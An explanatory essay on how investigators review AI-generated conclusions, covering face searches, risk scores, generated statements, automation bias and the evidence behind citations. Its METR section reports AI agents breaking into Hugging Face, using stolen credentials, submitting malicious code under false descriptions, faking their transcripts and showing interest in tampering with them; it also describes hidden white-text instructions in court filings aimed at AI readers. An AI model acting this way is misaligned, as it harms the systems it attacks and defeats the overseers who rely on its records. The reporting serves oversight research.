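# Human review of AI-generated conclusions in investigations

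## What it means to review an AI conclusion in an investigation

Investigators have used software for decades to store and search what they collect, and more recently the software has begun to return answers. Police officers, fraud examiners, corporate investigators and intelligence analysts now receive a face that may belong to the suspect, a warning that a payment looks fraudulent, a summary of a file that nobody has had time to read, or a draft of the report they were about to write. Somebody then has to decide whether to use it. Vendors and police agencies defend the technology by pointing out that the officer remains responsible for checking. But whether the officer can check depends on what the officer receives along with the answer.

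An AI conclusion is a statement, match, score or narrative that an AI system produces and an investigator might act on. The reviewer is whoever must decide whether the investigation may use it, which could be the investigator, a supervisor or a prosecutor.

In a hypothetical case, an AI tool reads 200,000 company messages, marks 4,000 as relevant, and reports with "high confidence" that manager A steered three contracts to one supplier and that nobody else took part. The tool has given a single confidence rating to several claims that need different checks. A reviewer could probably use purchasing records to confirm whether the supplier won the three contracts. The claim that A steered them concerns influence and intent, so somebody has to read A's words to judge it. The claim that nobody else took part also covers the 196,000 messages the tool set aside and any conversations held outside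 the messages.

### Four kinds of conclusion

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) sorts police AI tools by what they do with their input: analysis (recognising a face, transcribing a recording), synthesis (combining data to predict or profile) and generation of new content. These categories work well for comparing tools, but a reviewer's work divides a little differently, according to what there is to check.

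When a UK police force has a picture of a suspect from CCTV or a phone, it can compare the image with the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar images as possible matches, and an operator verifies any match before passing it to the investigating officers. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 252,798 uses of this technique in 2024. Because the software ranks faces by likeness, its list can have a top entry even when the person in the picture is not in the database. The reviewer therefore has to compare the images and be free to conclude that none of them match.

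A score or alert gives the reviewer less to look at, and often less time. In live facial recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and the system alerts nearby officers when the likeness passes a set threshold. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it as of March 2026. By POST's figures, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. That is a good record, but an officer cannot tell from an alert alone whether it is one of the ten false ones. Fraud and risk scores are even harder to review because there are no two faces to compare. The reviewer has to know which facts went into the score and whether the case contains something the score does not account for.

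AI-generated text in investigations includes summaries, witness statements and draft reports. Mark43, a software company that serves more than 300 public safety agencies, sells one tool that helps officers draft reports from dispatch records and body camera footage and another that summarises cases for investigators and supervisors. The company said in The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* that dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating them. In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool that wrote witness statements. One statement said a woman had "average height and brown hair", though nobody had described her in the interview. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* and warn that a language model's safeguards may also omit profanity that somebody did use, when the exact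 words can be an element of the offence.

The reviewer of a generated text has to check its statements against the source item (the original recording, document or image) to catch additions, and go through the source item to catch omissions. The second check is slow because it requires reviewing the material that the summary was meant to save people from reading.

The narrative comes last and joins facts into an explanation. Veritone, another vendor, offers a tool that builds summaries and timelines from cold-case files and flags gaps, such as a witness nobody reinterviewed. Police1's *How Veritone Assess is helping investigators move cold cases forward*, which gives the vendor's view, quotes a Veritone employee describing the investigator as "acting as the reviewer". Police1's *Turning data into decisions* describes generative AI that goes further, drawing link charts and highlighting "probable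 scenarios", but says that no single agency has all of these capabilities and that some are still in pilots.

A narrative can be wrong even when every fact in it is right, because the error may be in how the facts are connected. In the invented case, A may have approved all three contracts and may have known the supplier for years, but "steered" is an inference that connects those facts. The reviewer has to test that inference and ask what other story the same facts would support, such as that the supplier was cheapest. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, worries about systems that name a likely suspect and leave police to work backwards from the name. "We've never started with an answer," he told Stateline, the news service whose article The Spokesman-Review carried. "Never" seems too strong, since detectives have always had tip-offs and hunches, although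 a detective can ask an informant how he knows.

### How a lead comes to pass for evidence

A lead is information that justifies further enquiry but does not itself prove anything. All four kinds of AI conclusion should be treated as leads. Before anyone bases a decision about a person on them, they need corroboration, meaning evidence obtained independently of the AI output.

Details that reviewers need can be lost when an AI conclusion passes from one person to the next. In a face search, for example, the operator sees the blurred photograph and the whole list of candidates, but the investigator receives only one name. The supervisor reads in the log that facial recognition identified the suspect, and the prosecutor may read only that the police did. Even though no one has lied, no one after the operator has seen the second-best candidate. POST notes that a face search played a part in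 a wrongful arrest in January 2026.

Calder and colleagues describe the same drift in generated text in England and Wales. A detail that a language model adds to a witness statement can pass into the police summary of the case, and from there into the decision to charge. If the defendant then pleads guilty, there is no trial or cross-examination, and the prosecution's case at sentencing may rest on that summary. According to official figures they cite, 73 per cent of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court end in guilty pleas. If the case goes to trial, the error can instead hurt the prosecution, because the witness may contradict the added detail and the defence can use the contradiction against her. Most of the paper's examples are hypothetical, so they show where an error could spread but not how often this happens.

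Tools also work from the output of other tools. One transcribes an interview, another translates the transcript, a third summarises the translation, and the person who reviews the summary may not know that the transcript was translated.

In the one well-documented real case, the AI-generated claim went to a council's advisory group, not a court. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on public events, a report on the risks of admitting Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters to a match at Aston Villa. The report cited a match against West Ham in November 2023 as the club's most recent in the UK, but that match never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

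Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, set out his preliminary views in a letter to the Home Secretary. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. The group's chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that the group might place on it. The chief constable told both the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI. He later wrote to the committee that he had understood that the match came from a Google search. By the time the claim reached the top of the force, it had lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and what had happened to it since.

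The dates don't really support blaming Copilot for the ban on the fans, though Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* comes close to doing so. The group had already advised against admitting away fans on 16 October, eight days before the written report, but Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were in the commanders' minds by then. He also lists seven other inaccuracies in the report and traces none of them to an AI tool. *MPs urge reform of local decision-making after fan ban review* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Home Affairs Committee likewise put the AI material among other inaccurate and unverified claims. People were already not checking the file very hard when the made-up football match was added to it. Cooke blames confirmation bias, saying that the force expected trouble from these supporters and that this expectation shaped what it presented.

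### Why investigations are hard to review

Unlike a proofreader, who can compare a copy with the original page, an investigator who must decide whether manager A steered contracts has no correct answer to check a conclusion against, and may never get one. Even a meeting summary has this problem if nobody recorded the meeting, because a dispute about the summary then depends on whose memory people trust.

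The data are also incomplete. West Midlands Police consulted only the Dutch police about the club's supporters, nobody recorded the video meeting, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. In many investigations, people with something to hide also keep the data incomplete by moving to phone calls or using code words. Calder and colleagues warn that transcription and summary tools may garble or drop slang for illegal goods or people's roles.

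An early suspicion also determines where investigators look next. Suppose that in the invented case the company suspected A from the start and collected mostly A's messages. That selection would almost guarantee the conclusion "Nobody else took part," and the tool's output would look like independent support for what the company already believed.

Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. A reviewer might act on a wrong output, as when the company suspends A because the tool misread a joke. A reviewer might also overlook something the tool did not raise, such as a second manager whom nobody looks at because he appears nowhere in the 4,000 messages. I expect this second mistake to go unnoticed for longer, because the second manager won't protest as A will.

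 The oversight mistake is the quieter one, because it produces no accusation for anyone to contest.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats automation bias as a reason to doubt that human approval changes much. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that are formally made by a person but in practice by a machine. It cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. This suggests that the officers' review changed little, but doesn't prove it, because officers who check carefully will also agree with a good tool most of the time. One would also need to know what they did in the cases where VioGén was wrong.

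### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. For investigations, it helps to split "relevant information" into the evidence, stated uncertainty, and notice of missing data, because a tool can supply one and leave out the others. The reviewer needs all three, along with the power to reject the conclusion. Good intentions still matter, because no design will work if the reviewer only wants to close the file. Each of these four needs supports the others, as variations on the invented contracts case show.

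Suppose the reviewer gets a careful confidence level for each claim, a list of the mailboxes the tool never read, and full authority to reject the conclusion, but cannot open the messages. She has no grounds for using that authority, because the confidence levels are more assertions from the same tool, and she cannot learn from the list whether the messages the tool did read support the charge against A.

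In another invented version, the reviewer has the messages, but the AI's conclusion carries a single "high confidence" rating with no stated uncertainty. The evidence for two of the contracts is plain instructions from A, while the evidence for the third is one ambiguous line. She has one morning to review 4,000 messages. She opens a few, which happen to concern the two well-supported contracts, and signs off on all three without seeing the ambiguous line.

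Missing data can mislead even a diligent reviewer. In the hypothetical case, suppose the reviewer reads every message the tool cites, finds them genuine, and agrees that they justify the stated confidence about A. She is free to reject the conclusion but sees no reason to, because nobody has told her that the company never collected its managers' phone messages, where A's partner made the arrangements.

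If a reviewer lacks the power to reject the AI's conclusion, her checking can't change it. She may find that a key message concerns a different supplier, but the form on her screen offers only "confirm", or her manager has already briefed the board. A similar problem arose in Poland, where a system sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. According to the EDPS paper, advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

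### What investigators asked for

For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve investigators from three teams in one UK law enforcement agency. All twelve worked on the type of crime for which the researchers were designing an AI tool. The agency did not allow recordings, so the researchers relied on the interviewers' notes, from which they drew 827 distinct requirements.

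Much of what the investigators wanted was modest. One asked for a summary report with every decision the tool makes, and another thought it enough to have a few key elements to "go back and review". One said that a confidence score next to the report might give people more trust in the tool, and that he would rather see when its confidence was low. Several insisted that a human assess the tool's output, and one wanted to still be able to make the decision by hand. They cared about speed, but one would rather wait longer for a more accurate result. Two offered to spend time giving feedback or explaining why they had changed an output.

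These are wishes from a small group, and the study did not test whether a summary report or a score would help anyone catch an error. It is a little worrying that the notes so often mention explanations and scores as ways to build trust, because a reviewer needs them at least as much to decide when to withhold it.

The notes cover access to evidence, stated uncertainty and the power to reject in some form, but contain almost nothing about notice of missing data. The investigators worried that an AI would lose the context of material it had read, and they wanted a person to look at such material. But the published findings include no request for a list of what the tool never searched or could not open. That request may be among the functional requirements, which Nowack and colleagues had to keep confidential. Or perhaps nobody thought of it, since a screen full of results gives a busy investigator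 little reason to ask about the files that aren't on it.

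## Seeing the evidence behind the conclusion

To review an AI conclusion, an investigator needs the evidence behind it and a way to work through that evidence. In open-source intelligence, the practice of investigating with public material alone, investigators must find, verify and document each piece of evidence in a transparent and repeatable way (Mukhopadhyay, 2024, *OSINT Clinic*). A tool that returns a finished paragraph breaks that rule unless someone, usually the reviewer, reconstructs the steps.

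### Checking one claim at a time

The reviewer first splits the conclusion into single claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own. For each claim, she reads the source item, with enough of the surrounding material to understand it, and checks whether it supports the claim. She then checks the item's provenance, including whether the copy matches the original. She assesses the inference that joins the claims last, because there is little point in debating it until she knows which claims have passed these checks.

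Suppose the tool in the invented case links its statements about manager A to particular messages. The reviewer's notes on five claims might look like this.

| Claim in the tool's report (invented) | What the tool cites | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier won all three contracts | A's message congratulating the supplier | Purchasing records contain three signed contracts | Stands, because of the records |
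| 2. A had a rival left out of the second tender | A's message to a buyer: "Leave them out of this round" | The message is on the mail server and "them" is the rival. The buyer's reply mentions that the rival's safety certificate has lapsed | Stands, with an innocent explanation to check |
| 3. A told the supplier a rival's price before the third tender | A's message to the supplier: "You'll need to come down a bit" | The message is genuine but mentions no rival and no rival's price | Fails: the citation is real but does not support the claim |
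| 4. A asked the supplier for a favour in return | A screenshot of a chat, which a colleague forwarded | Nobody has produced the original chat, and the colleague once applied for A's job | Unresolved until somebody finds the original |
| 5. Nobody else took part | Nothing | No single message could show this | Citations cannot settle it |

Claim 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Its link leads to a real message from A to the supplier about price, so a reviewer who only checks that the citation exists will accept the claim. She has to compare the claim with the message and check whether the message gives the rival's price. Academic peer reviewers also have to check claims against the sources they cite. Some participants in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had become more alert to bad citations as AI-generated references spread. They saw the appeal of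 having an AI do the checking but weren't sure they could rely on its judgment.

For claim 4, reading the screenshot more carefully won't help, because a good forgery can look identical to a real screenshot. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes Arbuckle v Tanner, a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real court transcriber who had neither made nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, stresses that they found the problem by going outside the document. The reviewer of A's case can do the same by asking the supplier for its copy of the chat.

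The surviving claims don't support the tool's conclusion that "A steered three contracts". None of them connects A with the award of the first contract. On the third, they show only that A haggled, which companies generally want managers to do. On the second, A did exclude a rival, but may have had a good reason. The reviewer can test the two explanations by looking for the evidence each would have left. If the certificate really lapsed, whoever issued it will have the date, and A should have treated other bidders in the same position the same way. The company has a lead that justifies a phone call or two.

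The reviewer should also note which version of the report she checked. Hopkins mentions a Florida lawyer who said he had removed fabricated authorities from an AI-generated draft, but the uncorrected draft reached the appeal court.

### What different levels of access reveal

What a reviewer can check depends on what she can open. With the output alone, she can catch contradictions within the text and statements that conflict with what she knows or can look up. The West Midlands Police report, for example, mentioned a football match that never took place, which anyone with a list of past fixtures could have caught. But she can't catch a plausible false statement about private events from the output alone, because a sentence like "A told the supplier a rival's price" reads the same whether or not there is a message behind it.

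Citations let her catch invented sources and, if she opens them, real sources that don't support the claim. But they won't help her find what the tool omitted. A link that opened only A's line about leaving the rival out wouldn't show her the buyer's reply about the safety certificate. She might never see a message in which A argued for the rival, because the tool had no claim to cite it for.

With the full source items, the reviewer can read whole threads, search for messages that count against the conclusion and compare copies with originals. But she may still not see the same text that the AI tool processed. In Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, another case that Hopkins describes, a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings, most of it telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. The court was not using AI to decide the filing, so the hidden text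 did not affect the decision. But if someone had summarised those filings with an AI tool, a reviewer comparing the summary with the page on her screen would not have known why it was so favourable. She needs the text that the software extracted as well as the page.

The fullest access adds the query, the settings and the software version, so that somebody can repeat the run. The query can show whether the company asked a leading question. If it asked the tool to find messages showing that A favoured the supplier, it would get some, as it probably would for any manager who deals with suppliers. Repeating the run also exposes unstable answers, because language models usually generate text with some randomness and can answer the same question differently. If the claim about the rival's price turns up in only two runs out of five, the reviewer has good reason to distrust it. A stable answer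 can still be wrong, because the tool may misread a joke the same way every time, and rerunning it won't add messages that nobody collected.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During six days on OpenAI's premises, they had more access than most outside reviewers get, with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

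METR's researchers could not read all the transcripts themselves. A transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and one that long would take a person weeks to read. So METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the material, pick out passages and write analyses, which came to well over a thousand pages. The researchers spot-checked what they could, but the excerpts made little sense without their context, the analyses were often hard to follow, and the team had to defer to the agents a good deal.

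Some of the errors it caught were serious. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear in its write-up that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first may have overstated how worrying the episode was. About 5 per cent of the attackers were also running on Sol. The researchers saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

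The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because some attackers had worked out how to fake parts of their records. In at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. In one of them, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests like this. Subtler ones would be harder to find, and the researchers know their AI-run search missed several cases.

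OpenAI also limited METR's access. It chose the dates in scope, and the agreed questions left out its safeguards and its own response to the attack. METR could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, so METR could not query it or rerun most of the agents to see whether they would do the same again.

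The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, and OpenAI supplied a broader set after the researchers questioned whether the first was complete. To test how much their transcripts covered, the researchers picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they could see a bit over 90 per cent of that activity.

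The wording of a query also made a large difference. Using narrow criteria, an AI classifier found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier estimates were about 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that included other ways of cheating the scoring system. Anyone who saw only one of these figures, without the criteria, would have had difficulty judging it.

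The message counts are probably the most reliable part of the report. The accounts of why agents joined the attack are less reliable because they depend on passages that Sol selected and that the researchers could not always verify in depth. METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted the sort of access that American air-crash investigators have. The complaint is fair about publication, since OpenAI could redact anything non-public and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. It is less convincing about reading the transcripts. OpenAI attested that they were unredacted, the researchers noticed no sign to the contrary, and no terms of access would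 have let three people read them all in six days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

### Looking at the evidence before the answer

The METR researchers suspected that their agents' summaries had influenced their impressions of the attack. Forensic examiners have had a similar problem for much longer. An automated fingerprint identification system compares a print from a crime scene with a database and gives an examiner a ranked list of the most similar prints to judge. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim studied whether the ranking affects examiners' judgments.

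In an experiment published in 2012, researchers gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of fifteen prints, a total of 55,200 comparisons, as part of their normal casework. The researchers had changed the position of the matching print in the lists. According to the summary by Stewart and Kukucka (2025) in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Because the examiners were professionals doing their usual work, it is hard to attribute the effect to careless volunteers.

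People make many mistakes matching faces even when the order of the candidates tells them nothing. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested students on lists of eight faces that commercial software had picked from a very large database of Australian passport photos. Half the lists included an older photo of the passport applicant, and the researchers shuffled the order. The students had to find the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there. The 36 students included in the analysis were right on 45 per cent of the lists for adults, 41 per cent for adolescents and 39 per cent for children. They completed 300 lists in about 50 minutes, or ten seconds a list, so haste may explain some of the errors.

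Experience didn't seem to help much, however. In a second experiment, White and colleagues found that 24 passport officers who use the software in their daily work did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. These error rates don't apply directly to real passport checks, where a list very rarely contains a match. Face recognition software has also improved since 2015, but the people reading the lists still make mistakes. Stewart and Kukucka put the average error rate of professional examiners in later simulated tasks at around 30 per cent.

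Their own experiment tested for bias directly, and the results were more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. They showed 149 members of the public two robbers caught on camera, each with three possible matches, all presumably innocent. For one robber, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the score of 98 as the most similar, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with 84. But the scores made no real difference to whom they picked. The three candidates drew 34.5, 31.8 and 33.6 per cent of the identifications.

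For the other robber, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details, and these did change the choices. The man said to have convictions for similar crimes received 51 per cent of the identifications, compared with 26 per cent for the man said to have been in prison at the time and 23 per cent for the man said to have served in the Coast Guard.

These results don't establish that stories mislead people more than numbers do. The first set of faces was white and the second black, and most participants were white, so the second task may have been harder for them. Also, only 21 of the 149 met the researchers' standard on the attention check. Still, a narrative about manager A contains the kind of incriminating background that raised the error rate in this study.

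The forensic remedy is called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime scene evidence and records what she sees before looking at the suspect's material. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert examines the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. An expanded version covers any decision and puts first the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Biased and Biasing* connects the method with the FBI's wrongful identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, from a fingerprint in the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Government inspectors found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error, and the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response.

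Stewart and Kukucka propose something similar for face searches. The system would hide the scores and shuffle the candidates until the examiner had recorded a decision. She could change her decision after seeing the scores, as long as she documented the change. A second examiner would then check the result without knowing the first one's decision. Hiding that decision matters because experts respond to one another's verdicts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites work in which fingerprint experts tended to abandon their own earlier matches after hearing that a previous evaluation had produced a wrong match. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, recommend the Dutch national police's fingerprint workflow, which includes steps against bias, as a benchmark for other forces.

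The order can matter for text as well. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read consumer reviews and an AI summary of them. The summary influenced them most when it came first and was negative. When it came after the reviews, it often didn't change their opinion. Shoppers have less at stake than investigators, but their task is close to that of a reviewer who reads a set of messages and an AI summary of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists' judgments shifted towards an AI system's predictions whether or not the system was accurate, and that time pressure seemed to make the shift larger. More experienced pathologists appeared to keep to their own view a little more.

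In the invented case, the reviewer could read the thread about the second tender and write a line on what she thinks happened before she reads the tool's report. If she writes "rival excluded, certificate problem" and then reads "A rigged the tender" in the report, she has a disagreement to look into. If she had read the report first, she might have taken the certificate problem for an excuse.

This method requires her to go through the evidence twice, first without knowing the tool's answer and then knowing it. At thirty seconds a message, reading all 4,000 messages would take more than 33 hours, so she would have to limit the first reading to the threads on which the accusation depends. But if she is given a folder full of A's messages, she will know whom the tool suspects. To prevent this, a colleague could remove the names and mix in similar threads from other managers. Stewart and Kukucka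 similarly suggest adding people who cannot be guilty to face searches, such as lookalikes who died before the crime.

### Whether citations and explanations help people catch errors

Most reviewers will get a paragraph with links, and perhaps the tool's explanation of its answer. Few will get an anonymised set of threads. Links make an answer more believable. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one or five citations as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations earned no more trust than one. People trusted answers with random citations less, so some must have noticed that something was wrong. However, the experiment measured how much people trusted an answer, not whether they could find the mistake in it.

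Many people don't check the references a chatbot gives them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tracked how often users of several chatbots hovered over a reference or clicked on it. Both rates were below 25 per cent on every system. ChatGPT's users were the most diligent, hovering about 22 per cent of the time and clicking about 12 per cent. Users were still highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

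He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested whether the layout of a chatbot's sources affects how much people check them. They had 372 Americans write a short essay on a policy question with the help of a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways: in a list that the user had to unfold, on a card that appeared when the mouse passed over a citation, at the foot of each answer, or in a sidebar aligned with the text they supported. Each participant had to cite at least four sources, which ought to have encouraged some checking. Participants often hovered over citations, but in every layout they clicked through to a full source less than once per round of conversation. The layout also had no significant effect on their trust in the chatbot.

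The way citations were displayed did seem to affect how people used the sources. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored better on combining sources in their essays, but with few citations the sidebar seemed to get in the way. People with hover cards scored better on weighing evidence as citations increased. Those who had to unfold the list spent an average of 69 seconds reading sources, against 23 for those with hover cards, so a little inconvenience may not be bad. But an AI system marked the essays, and He and Liu did not plant any errors for people to find. An essay could therefore score well on combining sources and still repeat a false claim from one of them.

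*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) makes the comparison closest to an investigator's problem. It gave people AI-generated answers along with the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model. Compared with the document alone, the explanation made people accept more of the answers and put more trust in the AI that produced them, while the passages made people accept fewer. People didn't say they trusted the explanation itself any more than the document or the passages. The study also reports that people were worse at detecting AI errors alongside these shifts, so the added trust probably led them to miss some mistakes. People given the passages may have rejected some answers because the extracts were too short to confirm them.

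Police officers also seem to like explanations. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026), nine public safety professionals tried a tool that analyses video from patrol robots. They reported greater confidence with its AI-written explanations but worried about false alarms. The study did not measure whether their confidence was justified. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that the best way to display sources is still unclear, and that much of the research uses general-knowledge questions.

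For now, the safer design is probably to show the original passage beside each claim, with a link to the whole thread, and to hide the tool's explanation until the reviewer has made up her mind. An explanation of why A's message shows corruption is itself an AI conclusion that she has to check.

### When the evidence is secret, private or too large

Agencies and companies have good reasons to restrict access to some information. Where the restriction is official secrecy, the usual solution is to give the reviewer security clearance. Nowack and colleagues, who interviewed UK investigators, needed clearance before they could see the agency's data or meet its staff. They knew the interviewees by first name only, and afterwards discussed their findings with the agency so that it could validate them. If an agency can clear university researchers, it can presumably clear one of its own supervisors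 to open the source items behind a conclusion.

Trade secrets are a fairly weak objection to showing a reviewer the evidence, because she rarely needs the code or the model, which are mostly what a vendor wants to protect. She needs the query, the settings, the version and a way to run the tool again, and a vendor can supply those without revealing how the software works. If a dispute in court does involve the code, a judge can issue a protective order, which lets named people examine confidential material for use only in that case. What a defendant may demand to see depends on the country's law.

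Most of the 200,000 messages in the invented case come from people whom nobody suspects of anything, so privacy calls for more care. The reviewer needs only the threads behind the claims and a way to search for contrary evidence, and someone outside the investigation can black out medical or family details first. Each gap should be labeled with the kind of material removed, so that she can ask for it if it matters. OpenAI and METR did something similar in the published report, agreeing on wording to describe redactions where they occurred.

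A clearance or court order can't solve the problem of volume, so when there is too much evidence to read, the reviewer has to sample it. Suppose she draws 100 of the 4,000 marked messages at random and finds that all of them are relevant. If 3 per cent of the 4,000 were wrongly marked, the chance of drawing 100 relevant messages in a row would be about 0.97^100, or just under 5 per cent. She can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the share of wrongly marked messages is below 3 per cent. (Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit.) That may be enough to judge how well the tool sorted the messages, but it doesn't protect A, because 3 per cent of 4,000 is 120 messages and the accusation may depend on one of them. The reviewer therefore has to read every message that the company means to use against him.

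## Judging how certain the conclusion is

After reading the evidence behind a claim, the reviewer still has to decide how much to rely on the claim. Most tools display a number or phrase to help, such as the "high confidence" in the invented contracts case or the 0.83 that a face search might show beside a photograph. These numbers and phrases can stand for at least four different quantities, only one of which is the probability that the conclusion is true.

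### Four numbers that look alike

A similarity score is a system's measure of how alike two items are. Face recognition software turns each face into a template, a long list of numbers, and compares the templates. A common formula is cosine similarity, s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), where a and b are the two templates. The result is 1 when the lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. Vendors can then convert the result to any scale. The Cognitec software behind the UK's Police National Database uses thresholds such as 0.8. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* gives thresholds between 3052 and 3981 for the Idemia software that the Home Office has chosen for a new national system. The Idemia scale is probably safer because people are unlikely to mistake its scores for percentages.

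Systems score matches on arbitrary scales, so a threshold that suits one system means nothing on another. Essex Police said it would set the threshold for its live face recognition at "0.6 or above" to treat different groups equally. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners pointed out that the figure came from tests of NEC's software, but Essex was using Corsight's.

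A model's stated confidence is the confidence it attaches to its own answer. If the model chooses among fixed answers, this is usually the highest probability it computes for any of them, c = max p(y | x), where x is the input and y is a possible answer. A language model can also write "high confidence" or "90 per cent" in its text. It generates those words in the same way as the rest of the sentence, so they may not be based on any calculation.

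A stated confidence is a calibrated probability if it matches the proportion of conclusions given that confidence that are correct. For example, 80 per cent of the conclusions given 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Formally, P(correct | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence. Reviewers tend to assume that the confidence they are given is calibrated.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another: LR = P(evidence | explanation 1) / P(evidence | explanation 2). The invented message from A about the second tender reads "Leave them out of this round". The tool could be 99 per cent confident that A wrote it, and be right. But if A would have been just as likely to write it out of caution, because a rival's safety certificate had lapsed, as out of corruption, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message gives the reviewer no reason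 to favour either explanation.

To get a probability from a likelihood ratio, the reviewer also needs the odds before the evidence came in. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. The odds beforehand can matter a lot, as in a face search.

### A search of 16 million people

Suppose police search a burglar's picture against 16 million people on file. The software makes one false match per million comparisons. The burglar has a 50 per cent chance of being on file, and if he is, the software has a 90 per cent chance of finding him.

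These numbers are invented, but one false match in a million is not an unfair choice. From 30 November 2026 the US standards institute NIST will admit new developers to its database-search tests only if one of their algorithms misses at most 2.5 per cent of true pairs at that same false match rate. About three in ten algorithms don't meet this standard, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports. The entry test compares one photograph with one other, however, and the police are making 16 million comparisons at once:

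- false candidates expected: 16,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 16
- true candidates expected: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- share of candidates who are the burglar: 0.45 / 16.45 = 2.7 per cent

A candidate picked at random is therefore the burglar about 3 per cent of the time. Corroboration can raise that figure a great deal, but the search provides no further evidence.

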